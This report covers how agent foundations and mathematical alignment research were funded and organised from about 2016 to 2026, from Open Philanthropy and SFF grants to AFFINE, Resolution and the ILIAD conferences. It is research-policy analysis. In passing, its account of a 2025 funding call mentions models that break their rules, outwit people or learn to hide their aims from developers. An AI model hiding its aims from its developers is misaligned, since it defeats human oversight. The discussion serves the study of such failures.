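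Open Philanthropy's grants were general support, so MIRI could spend them on the engineering-heavy programme that was its main effort from 2017. Open Philanthropy had cited an agent foundations result as its main new reason for giving more, but its grants probably funded the engineering-heavy programme more than agent foundations.

### After 2020

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed its general support for MIRI after 2020. MIRI's accounts are consistent with this, since its total revenue in 2022 was $1.9 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy alone had been giving it each year. Open Philanthropy may not have turned MIRI down, because MIRI had little need to ask for money in those years.

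Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants through their foundation, Good Ventures. MIRI thanked him by name and did not describe the gift as a grant from Coefficient Giving. The gift equals about two-thirds of all the general support that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI since 2016. But MIRI had by then turned from technical research to campaigning, so the gift does not indicate a new interest in agent foundations.

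Open Philanthropy meanwhile paid for other kinds of theory. After a first grant to the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group that Christiano founded, it gave the centre another $1.25 million over two years. The centre looks for alignment methods that developers could use in existing machine learning systems and that would keep working in later ones, so it avoids the main objection to MIRI's agenda.

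The funder made at least three sizeable theoretical grants in 2025:

- Timaeus received $1,557,000 in January, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates the shape of a learning problem to what a model learns, to study how training data and design affect a network's behaviour in new situations.
- Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) received $1,686,290 in April for a summer fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Its fellows are academics who look for parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy for the same purpose was $239,000.
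- Epistea, an organisation that hosted the 2025 ILIAD conference, received $200,000 for that event, according to Good Ventures.

These grants total about $3.4 million, less than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in either 2020 or 2021. The conference grant is the closest to agent foundations, which is one of the subjects in mathematical alignment. The PIBBSS and Epistea grants came from the field-building budget, not the technical AI safety budget, so they were meant at least partly to support people rather than a particular theory.

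### Theory in the 2025 call for proposals

The clearest recent statement of the funder's view is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research that closed to most applicants that April. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others, which it advised applicants to avoid if they had a choice. Most of the favourites were experiments on language models, such as looking for inputs that make a model break its rules.

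Part of its reasoning is close to MIRI's. The staff wrote that many current safety methods would probably fail once AI systems could outwit people. They wanted "a more principled theory" that would help people judge how far to trust a system as it became more capable. They compared this goal to the engineering of nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because validated theories explain how they work. But the theory they had in mind was about trained networks. One of their favourite areas was estimating the probability of bad behaviour too rare to show up in tests, using information about what happens inside the model. Another area, which they did not mark as a favourite, was the mathematics of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when many would fit the data equally well. This could help predict whether a model will learn to hide its aims from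 its developers.

In the accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) required theorists in this second area to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic conditions and to check that real networks do not commonly violate their claims. The staff preferred experiments to theory except on questions that no experiment could settle, such as those involving every possible input.

Agent foundations fell under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", one of the three areas with a high bar. The guide invited work on what agency is and how to identify agents, which kinds of superintelligent mind would be stable when reflecting on themselves, and whether an AI's goals are distinct from its beliefs. The question about stability is close to MIRI's tiling problem. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult subjects, and the staff preferred projects that linked their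 ideas to experiments, such as testing a method for identifying agents in a simulated world where something like agency emerges.

The staff wrote in the guide that the subject "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that they might lack the expertise to separate useful proposals from misguided ones. They gave the same warning, in the same words, about attempts to design AI models that people can understand more easily. The warning still repeats two of the 2016 findings, slow progress and a shortage of qualified judges. The earlier objection about relevance is weaker here, since the staff accepted that research on agency might help people understand the risks.

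The admission about expertise weakens the case for the high bar. If a funder cannot tell good proposals from bad, demanding more of all of them protects it from wasting money but also makes it likely to miss good ones. Open Philanthropy faced a similar uncertainty in 2017 and changed its mind after finding an outside expert whose opinion it trusted. In 2025 its staff said that the list favoured subjects their evaluators knew, and that their priorities would probably change.

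It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving made new theoretical grants in 2026, and it does not seem to have announced a different view of agent foundations. The copy of the guide on its new website, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), carries a notice that some content may be out of date, but this looks like a general warning on older pages. A call with a January 2026 deadline was for AI governance work. A further technical call may follow, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a mentorship listing for people who want to learn grantmaking, includes the task of drafting a section of a future call after reading the literature and consulting outside researchers.

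## Why smaller funders still back unlikely but important research

Some donors fund work on a theory of agency even though they accept that it will probably not succeed. They think it could matter most if easier methods fail, and that large funders leave it short of money. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the mentorship programme MATS, published his version of this reasoning in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), shortly after giving $25,000 to the PIBBSS fellowship through Manifund.

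### The case for a long shot

Kidd thought PIBBSS mainly supported "blue sky" research, some of which had a low chance of success but might be critical in "worst case" scenarios. For example, early AI systems might be unable to do alignment research for people, an AI system's abilities might suddenly advance beyond the methods that had kept it safe, or advanced AI might take longer to arrive than he expected.

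A long wait for advanced AI would give slow research time to mature. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a general theory would be more valuable, but researchers would have to finish most of it beforehand, which MIRI's leaders doubted was possible.

Kidd preferred MATS's mixture of roughly half basic and half applied research, and did not claim that blue-sky research was the best use of the whole field's money. But AI companies and MATS already covered the applied side, so he thought it made sense for an organisation to concentrate on neglected basic research. Dewey had made a similar point about neglect in 2017.

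PIBBSS had also attracted people whom MATS was poorly designed to train. Kidd was looking for "connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of work. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months of support, whereas MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. His examples of PIBBSS's successes were Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study AI models, Martín Soto's work on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI companies liable for harm. Only Soto's work is agent foundations in the narrow sense, so the gift supported the subject alongside other kinds of research.

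Kidd said he did not know how to evaluate such research and preferred to defer to the experts at PIBBSS. Open Philanthropy had responded to a similar lack of expertise by demanding more of applicants. Kidd's approach lets unusual proposals through, but it works only if the experts choose well, and he had not examined how PIBBSS selected its fellows. He urged it to publish its selection process and ask for criticism. He also feared that it was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thought PIBBSS would probably have managed without his gift, and he gave the minimum its Manifund listing required, which left other donors time to consider the project.

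PIBBSS's staff only partly reassured him about the drift. Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, wrote that she had not been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing for lack of contact with real systems. She wanted 10 to 15 per cent of fellows to do experimental machine learning and would start to worry if the share rose above 20 per cent. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, preferred quick tests on present-day AI to the agent foundations habit of moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He still thought PIBBSS should host some research that did not suit his taste, especially after MIRI's change of course.

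Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether a programme that prized quick feedback would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Teixeira thought it would, and doubted that Carnot or Shannon had worked without help from the industry of their day. But Carnot could observe steam engines, whereas agent foundations researchers disagree about whether today's AI models are similar enough to the systems they want to understand.

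### How each funder decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most elaborate method. Its "S-process" (the S stands for simulation) came from Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. An application first goes to "speculators", trusted people with their own budgets who can approve a quick advance. An advance guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round, and few get in without one. Most organisations receive the advance within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months, according to the fund's 2026 guidance.

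In the full round, recommenders read the applications and enter a curve for each applicant showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the applicant's most urgent needs are met. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a budget, and the recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves. Tallinn, who provides most of the money, enters similar curves for how much he wants to entrust to each recommender, and he can change the final amounts.

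This method favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are indifferent. Suppose one of six recommenders ranks a theorist first and the other five would give nothing. A majority vote would reject the theorist, but under this method the one supporter can still fund them from their own share of the budget. Something close to this happened to Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that his whole $103,000 came from a panel of three whose theme was freedom. The main panel of six gave him nothing, as did a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views.

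In 2025 the main panel recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's $593,000. The panel included Soares and Bourgon of MIRI, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not publish how each member allocated money. MIRI was one of two charities that agreed to receive the grant for him, so it was willing to handle money for at least one theorist after parting with the team.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement's EA Funds, is simpler and can pay individuals directly. It replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). A fund manager evaluates each application and decides whether to estimate its value numerically. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one respondent guessed that managers made explicit estimates for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Between January 2022 and April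 2023, the fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, or half of those it did not reject at first sight (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*). It paid $12.16 million to 327 grantees, an average of about $37,000 each.

Manifund combines regranting, which it launched in 2023, with public listings that anyone can fund. Applicants post a proposal with a minimum sum, and donors can explain their gifts and question the applicant in the comments. Patreon has no application. Supporters judge a researcher such as Demski by his published work and can stop paying in any month.

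### How much agent foundations received

Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund are the easiest to add up. Its two rounds in 2021 distributed about $19.4 million across all causes, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The table covers the next four years and uses the amount due to each recipient, including advances that exceeded the final recommendation. For 2023 it includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn largely funded. The division into narrow and broad is approximate because the lists usually give a name and no description of the research.

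| Year | All causes ($ million) | Agent foundations, narrow sense ($ million) | Other theory of agency ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18.1 | None listed | 0.43: Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 0.37: James Payor, Jha | 1.26: Orthogonal, ACS, Hebbar, Fox |
| 2024 | 19.9 | 0.10: Eisenstat | 0.06: ACS |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 1.05: Eisenstat, AFFINE, Payor | 1.33: ACS, John Wentworth, David Lorell, CORAL |

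Narrow agent foundations received about $1.5 million over the four years, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Including other work on the theory of agency raises this to about $4.6 million, or 4 per cent. Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI was larger, at $7.7 million. Counting CORAL, Kosoy's research group, as narrow would add only $140,000. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, more than for all the narrow work in the table, although MIRI was mainly campaigning by then.

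The table leaves out PIBBSS because only some of its fellows study agency. PIBBSS received $460,000 in the first half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023) and $186,000 in the second half. The recommendation for PIBBSS in 2025 was $1,014,000, but $994,000 of that was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors gave the same amount by the end of June 2026. The table also leaves out two groups in the neighbouring field of mathematical alignment. The Topos Institute, which works on category theory, received about $1.6 million over the four years, and Timaeus received about $1.1 million.

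A comparable total for the Long-Term Future Fund would be incomplete because the fund made public reports optional in 2021. Of the 327 grantees in its 2023 report, 52, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. Gifts through Manifund and Patreon are small by comparison. Kidd's $25,000 was about one-fortieth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for PIBBSS a year later.

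The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. It expected to announce its main recommendations in September. Recommendations from three special rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, were expected by the end of November.

### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for AI safety, ended in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists include no grants for agent foundations, narrowly defined, in 2022 and two in 2023, while spending on all causes more than doubled. Orthogonal, which began in 2023, was due $713,000 that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

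Topos's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund fell from $653,000 in the second half of 2022 to $69,000 in the next round. This could be because the next round had a different panel of recommenders, rather than because of FTX. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, whose work on Cartesian frames uses category theory, among the recommenders for the larger grant.

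Individual researchers probably felt the shortage more. In a July 2023 post indexed in LessWrong's *Grants & Fundraising Opportunities*, Wentworth said that a lack of funding was limiting alignment grants. Another post in the index, from that August, announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was unusually short of money. Both fit the view that FTX's collapse hurt small grants, but a list of grants made cannot show which theorists would have received one without the collapse.

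### Short grants and a small circle

A theorist may need two years to produce anything, and these funders rarely promise support for that long. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders each round, requires a new application and warns that past support does not guarantee more. ACS, for example, received $425,000 in 2022, about $244,000 in 2023 and $64,000 in 2024, and was recommended for $706,000 in 2025. It may have had other income, but it could hardly have planned permanent posts around these grants.

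Matching pledges add to the fundraising work. Of ACS's 2025 recommendation, $306,000 depended on ACS raising $204,000 elsewhere by the end of that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund argues that pledges will make organisations less dependent on one donor. This is more plausible for an organisation with fundraising staff than for a lone mathematician. None of the narrow agent foundations grants in the 2025 list carried this condition.

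The funders also share money and people. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in 2021 and about $760,000 more in the second half of 2023, and his money also went to Manifund. Habryka helped design the S-process, served as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and launched Lightspeed Grants. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity named to receive Wentworth's and Lorell's 2025 grants. An applicant whom a few people doubt may therefore have few other funders to apply to.

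The overlap exists partly because few people understand the research, and most of them know one another. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers in 2016 were more independent, but MIRI thought they had missed the point of its work. Publishing the reasons for grants would help, because outsiders could check a judgement without having to make it themselves. Kidd did this for a $25,000 grant, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists give amounts and recipients but seldom include more explanation than the words "general support".

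### How freely to fund newcomers

Forum writers have argued over whether grantmakers should fund unknown young people who want a chance to prove themselves. One writer doubted that such people would know enough. When this writer tried to use or modify a piece of research, they usually found that they had not understood it, so they thought newcomers might need to build on earlier agent foundations work before they could contribute.

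The other writer disagreed, although they considered that work one of the best records of people trying to solve the core problems. They argued that most of it was unnecessary and that most people who studied it missed its deepest lessons. They thought newcomers should keep asking why a question had seemed worth investigating and what an answer would make possible, which would usually lead them to stop extending old results and move towards the harder underlying problems. The sceptic accepted that freer funding would probably reach many people who knew that earlier researchers had discovered real constraints on a solution, and admitted relying heavily on personal experience.

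Their exchange suggests that a grantmaker who cannot judge the mathematics could easily test applicants by asking why their question matters and what would follow from an answer. The test would exclude people who are only elaborating an existing formalism. An articulate applicant with a poor idea could still pass, so a small first grant, followed by a longer one if the work holds up, would be safer than a large first grant. Speculation grants already allow something close to this, but the decision on longer support comes within months, usually too soon for a theorist to have shown much.

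## Former MIRI researchers and small independent groups

Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) announces a group that includes three former members of MIRI's agent foundations team. Gillen writes that most AI safety work, including the group's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives soon, and that delaying it is generally more important than technical research. MIRI's leaders closed their team because they had reached much the same conclusions, but Gillen's group thinks it is still worth adding to the knowledge that alignment will need.

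These researchers see the old questions as unanswered. Gillen thinks most engineers can reason precisely about conditions they have never seen and design for them, but AI developers cannot. A theory of agents would let researchers ask sharper questions about how a superintelligence would behave after learning a great deal, modifying itself and dealing with other agents. Gillen also defends curiosity as a motive, because researchers who think only about the danger tend to drift away from the most confusing questions. MIRI had to divide a limited staff between research and campaigning. A theorist with little talent for campaigning can accept MIRI's priorities and still reasonably choose to do theory.

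### Demski's case for open research

When Demski lost his post in 2024, several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research. He made the tiling problem his main programme. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that few decision theories meet the tiling requirement, so it rules out many that would otherwise look good.

His example of past progress is a tool called a reflective oracle. Researchers first studied tiling in formal logic because logicians already had ways for a system to refer to itself, while probability theory had none. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benya Fallenstein developed a way to do this in probability theory at MIRI. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if that program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. It lets an agent that reasons by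 probability have beliefs about agents like itself.

Demski accepted that some research should stay private, roughly the kind that could make AI more dangerous. But MIRI's secrecy had left him burned out, and he disagreed with colleagues who thought it did not slow the research much. He planned to post more, perhaps write academic papers, and open some of his research calls to anyone. His early experiments with open calls had gone well.

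The evidence that openness speeds up theory is mainly his own experience, and nobody can test how MIRI's private research would have gone in public. Openness has at least made his work easier to judge, because a critic of the published tiling results can identify which assumption fails.

He also preferred funding from many people who valued the work, because he would not have to justify it regularly in grant applications. He never expected Patreon to be his main income. A reader suggested also setting up a Manifund page so that American donors could make tax-deductible donations.

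### One organisation or an umbrella

The others also needed an employer, and their supporters disagreed about what kind. The commenter who had drafted an open letter against the closure spent some weeks arranging fiscal sponsorship and advising the team on forming an organisation. The commenter expected it to start as an umbrella body for individual researchers and hoped it would grow into a more organised team with a leader and an agenda.

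Another commenter doubted that the team should try hard to agree on an agenda. They thought a shared direction was a good sign if it emerged from exploration, but a poor goal. They wanted an umbrella that made collaboration easy and left each researcher free, with proper organisation only for administration. The first commenter largely agreed that people should not be pushed to work more closely than they wanted.

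AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, was an attempt to build an umbrella organisation. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but, according to someone who helped run it, received relatively little money. Individuals still seemed likely to have to apply separately, and this person hoped someone would start a more structured organisation or join AFFINE and make it a better home for researchers.

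In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants for AFFINE, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The $244,000 total was a little more than MIRI spent on Garrabrant alone in 2023. The panel on freedom accounted for about two-thirds of it, and the main panel gave nothing to the algorithm design project. In the same round the fund recommended more than twice as much for Eisenstat's own research programme. Recommenders may have found it easier to back a person whose work they knew than a network whose members had no common plan. If so, researchers would have a reason to apply alone, which would leave the network with even less money.

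### What AFFINE does now

In 2026 AFFINE turned to teaching, with a seminar at Hostačov, a chateau near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May. Board and lodging were free for the 30 participants. AFFINE advertised the seminar as a way for newcomers to understand large parts of the alignment problem, and did not ask them for new research. The mentors it announced included Demski and Ramana Kumar, whose paper with Fallenstein had impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

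In their retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), the organisers say they believe researchers have not yet found satisfactory terms for stating the core problems of alignment. In their view, funders and employers reward visible results within months, so newcomers adopt someone else's framework and work on the parts that are easy to finish. They wanted AFFINE to give newcomers time to look for a better framework.

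Participants did not believe that nobody was judging their output, and they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers held a compulsory session halfway through the month and told everyone to stop focusing on presentable results. According to the retrospective, it helped to tell participants bluntly to attempt ambitious theory and nothing they could finish in a month. Good mentors were scarce, so participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and taught one another.

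A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These ratings come from people who chose to spend a month there, so they are weak evidence of whether participants will do better research, and the organisers warn against giving them much weight. It would be more informative to check in two years how many participants are still working on these questions, and what they are working on.

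Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, runs it with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer (Ouro). In a funding request on Manifund, AFFINE asked for enough to pay the three of them the minimum wage for two months while they raised money for a second seminar, planned for January. They also want to run a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that supports several research organisations. They had hoped to offer about ten participants a year-long fellowship after the first seminar, but it was still a plan that summer.

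### The former team at Resolution

A more structured organisation appeared about two years after MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus had founded a non-profit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant have joined its new agent foundations team with Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and junior researchers and interns later.

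One of their first three projects continues Demski's work on trust and concerns what makes one agent's authority over another legitimate. Another aims to find better foundations for game theory. The third, on concepts, builds on Eisenstat's theory of "condensation". While ordinary data compression aims for the shortest description of a whole body of data, condensation aims to store the information in separate pieces, so that anyone with a question about part of the data needs to consult only the relevant ones. The pieces serve as concepts. Eisenstat found conditions under which any two efficient ways of doing this must use nearly the same pieces. If this held for people and AI systems, they would have some common ground for understanding each other.

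Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is about eleven times the general support that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, and it was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving thus made a very large grant for theory in 2026, but it did not necessarily become more hopeful about agent foundations. At its launch, Resolution listed agent foundations as one of a dozen or so possible lines of work, alongside learning theory, game theory and scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

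Resolution's structure is a compromise between the two proposals of 2024. A handful of research directors will choose their own agendas, culture and staff, and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute. One large organisation can pay for extensive automated research and for the security that AI companies may demand before they share their best models. Resolution also intends to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused, which suits Demski's wish to avoid secrecy.

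The theorists joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their work. Gillen is unsure how much it will help. Demski has been more enthusiastic. AFFINE's retrospective quotes him as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" that let him keep making progress. The AFFINE organisers replied that AI models improve fastest on well-defined problems with easily checked answers, so progress will be limited by the supply of people who can find the right questions. Resolution's founders largely accept this premise, writing that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models lack the best researchers' judgement. They want experienced people to direct the models, while AFFINE wants to train more people to ask the questions.

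Gillen also worried that Resolution's research on automation might make AI systems more capable in general and so leave less time. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work, but according to the announcement, the team's decision to join is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else there. Another researcher wrote, in a discussion about academic freedom, that recent events had considerably lowered their opinion of Resolution as a place for open-ended thinking. This person expects the principles of agency to hold at every scale, from machines to states, and therefore thinks politics and economics can provide evidence about alignment. On that view, an institution that discourages unorthodox opinions would lose some of that evidence as well as goodwill.

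The arrangement also carries the risk that Resolution will stop supporting the team, as MIRI did. At MIRI's rates of pay, five researchers would cost about 1 per cent of Resolution's base grant each year, but a low cost did not protect the team at MIRI. Resolution's founders expect that some ideas from long-range agendas such as agent foundations can be applied to existing language models. Such work could provide the contact with real systems that critics have asked for, but Resolution could also come to judge the team by it, even though the team does not expect to be useful soon.

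Others who left MIRI are still funded by separate grants. James Payor was due $210,000 in 2025 for his own research. Duleba, MIRI's former head of communications, was working independently in 2026 and waiting for a decision from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Wentworth and Lorell

John Wentworth and David Lorell work together on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system's internal concept of a tree or a person might correspond to ours, and researchers could refer to that concept when specifying what the system should do.

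Their main mathematical idea is the "natural latent". A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. Take a bent coin and two long batches of tosses, X₁ and X₂. The coin's bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the bias is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
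- Redundancy: either batch is enough to work out the bias, at least approximately.

Suppose one mind uses a latent Λ that satisfies mediation, meaning that two batches of data are independent given Λ. Another mind uses a latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy exactly, meaning that Λ′ can be calculated from either batch alone. Given Λ, Λ′ cannot vary, because each of two independent batches fixes its value. So Λ determines Λ′, and anyone who knows the first mind's concept can translate it into the second's. Wentworth and Lorell published a 2025 paper on this result, including the approximate version needed for real data.

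The argument assumes that the two minds make the same predictions about the data and differ only in how they explain it. An AI system that predicts much better than people do would not meet this condition in general. The theorem also leaves open whether trained neural networks represent natural latents, and whether natural latents include the things people value. Experiments can partly answer these questions, so this programme is easier to test than most in the field.

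The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for Lorell in 2025. They had already received $330,000 of this as quick advances. Because the grants are separate, either researcher could continue if the other stopped, although the theory is still mostly associated with Wentworth.

### Kosoy and CORAL

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from the mathematics of machine learning. It asks what it means for an algorithm to be an agent, and what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn in a world too complicated for it to model fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions. It might state, for example, that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the rest open. An agent that believes a hypothesis H picks the policy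 π with the best guaranteed result:

max over π of [ min over μ in H of E(u | μ, π) ]

Here μ is one of the distributions in the set and u is the agent's utility. The agent can use the pattern it knows without assuming it knows the others. A typical theorem bounds the agent's regret, the gap between what it achieves and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

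The two peer-reviewed papers Kosoy published in 2025 prove results of this kind in settings much simpler than a world that contains a superintelligence. In one paper, the learner may give several answers at once when the evidence does not single one out. An agent that prepares for the worst case can also be too cautious. But a specialist in learning theory can check the proofs, which gives funders better evidence than they usually have in this field.

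The agenda depends heavily on Kosoy and has not brought in much money. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). This was less than it recommended for Payor, Wentworth or Lorell, though the group may have asked for less or had other income. Kosoy was also a mentor at AFFINE's 2026 seminar.

### Dovetail and Orthogonal

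Altair's group, Dovetail, studies whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be structured like one. A table listing the best move in every chess position would play as well as a program that plans ahead, without doing any planning, but it would be too large for any real computer. Dovetail wants to know when limits like this force a successful system to contain something like a model of the world and a process for choosing among actions. Developers can test a network's behaviour much more easily than they can interpret its internal workings, so they could use a theorem about this to work out what to look for inside.

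Dovetail consists of Altair and a few researchers and fellows. Its most visible recent outputs are a public wiki and Altair's 2025 essay defending agent foundations. It was not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 funding list, so its survival seems to depend on Altair finding individual grants and keeping people interested.

Orthogonal is the oldest of these organisations and looks the least active. Tamsin Leake's *Orthogonal* (2023) announced it as a European non-profit with several researchers who intended to work full time. Its main proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), was to give an AI system a goal defined completely in mathematics. The goal refers to a real occasion when a researcher received a question and later wrote an answer. The AI must work out what the researcher would have written in reply to a different question, such as what the AI should value.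 Its designers would not have to write down human values, but they would have to define mathematically which part of the physical world counts as the question and the answer, and an error there could change the goal entirely.

Leake shared most of MIRI's view of the danger and, unlike Demski, considered unlisted posts a sensible default for publication. Orthogonal's large grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund date from 2023, and Orthogonal does not appear on the 2025 list. In 2026 AFFINE's advertisement described Hölzer as formerly of Orthogonal, but AFFINE's later funding request and a July notice for a talk in Finland still linked Hölzer to Orthogonal. The Orthogonal name is still in use, but its people are now most visible through AFFINE.

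### Size, runway and dependence on one person

To compare grants as years of one person's work, the table divides each by $207,000, Garrabrant's pay and benefits at MIRI, and by a lower figure of $120,000. It leaves out other income, so it shows the scale of each grant rather than exactly how long the recipient's money would last.

| Group | Core people | Latest large grant known | Person-years it would buy | Depends most on |
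|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution's agent foundations team | 5 | A share of $160 million | Set by Resolution | Resolution's leaders and one funder |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2 | $488,000 (2025) | 2.4 to 4.1 | Wentworth |
| AFFINE | 3 | $244,000 (2025) | 1.2 to 2.0 | Its three organisers |
| CORAL | Kosoy and collaborators | $140,000 (2025) | 0.7 to 1.2 | Kosoy |
| Dovetail | Altair and a few others | None on the 2025 list | Unknown | Altair |
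| Orthogonal | Unclear in 2026 | $713,000 (2023) | 3.4 to 5.9, probably spent | Leake |

The best-funded research group apart from Resolution could pay its two members for only one or two years each. Small groups can pursue an unusual idea without persuading a director, but most would probably lose the idea if one person became ill, took another job or ran out of money. Resolution has more people who know the same body of work, so it could survive a departure.

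Resolution has also concentrated people who used to be spread more widely. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and admits that experienced researchers are scarce, so its hiring may leave other organisations short. Its head of research and several other staff have already come from Timaeus. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding outside research, which could help groups like Dovetail and CORAL, but they would then depend on the same original donor as Resolution.

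## Conferences and workshops on mathematical alignment

Researchers who work alone or in pairs need to meet people who understand their work well enough to find its mistakes. MIRI's agent foundations team gave its members such colleagues until the middle of 2024. That summer, ILIAD, a yearly conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, including agent foundations, began in Berkeley, California. Iliad, the organisation behind the conference, is also setting up a journal.

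Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, gave the organisers' reasons for bringing these subjects together. Most early alignment research appeared on forums. Far more now takes place in AI companies and at machine learning conferences, but it leans towards near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. The organisers accept that this focus makes sense now that researchers have capable models to test. But abstract, long-term work still has no venue that reliably attracts good criticism. Academics complain that alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent known results, while alignment researchers complain that academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. The organisers think both sides are partly right. They also point out that game theory and cybernetics grew faster after an early conference followed by a journal.

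This argument is about the quality of research, but it also bears on whether agent foundations can last. The field's few researchers would struggle to fill a large conference or review one another's papers impartially. As part of a wider field, they can share a venue, editors and funders with others. Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 for the 2025 conference in the same year that it set a high bar for proposals about the nature of agency. It seems very unlikely that it would give that much for a meeting on agent foundations alone.

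### Three conferences in Berkeley

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. In *Announcing ILIAD* (2024), Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel called its theme "ecumenical", but they set it an ambitious goal: to find the "True Names" of alignment. The phrase is forum slang for definitions of ideas such as "agent" or "goal" that stay correct even when a powerful system looks for ways around them. They planned five tracks:

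- Singular learning theory, led by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, uses geometry and statistics to study how neural networks learn.
- Agent foundations, led by Daniel Herrmann, uses logic, decision theory, game theory and economics to study how agents reason, cooperate and form desires.
- Causal incentives, led by Tom Everitt, uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent has a reason to do.
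- Computational mechanics, led by Paul Riechers, studies what a complex system must store about its past in order to predict its future.
- "How It All Fits Together", led by John Wentworth, was about the direction of the whole field.

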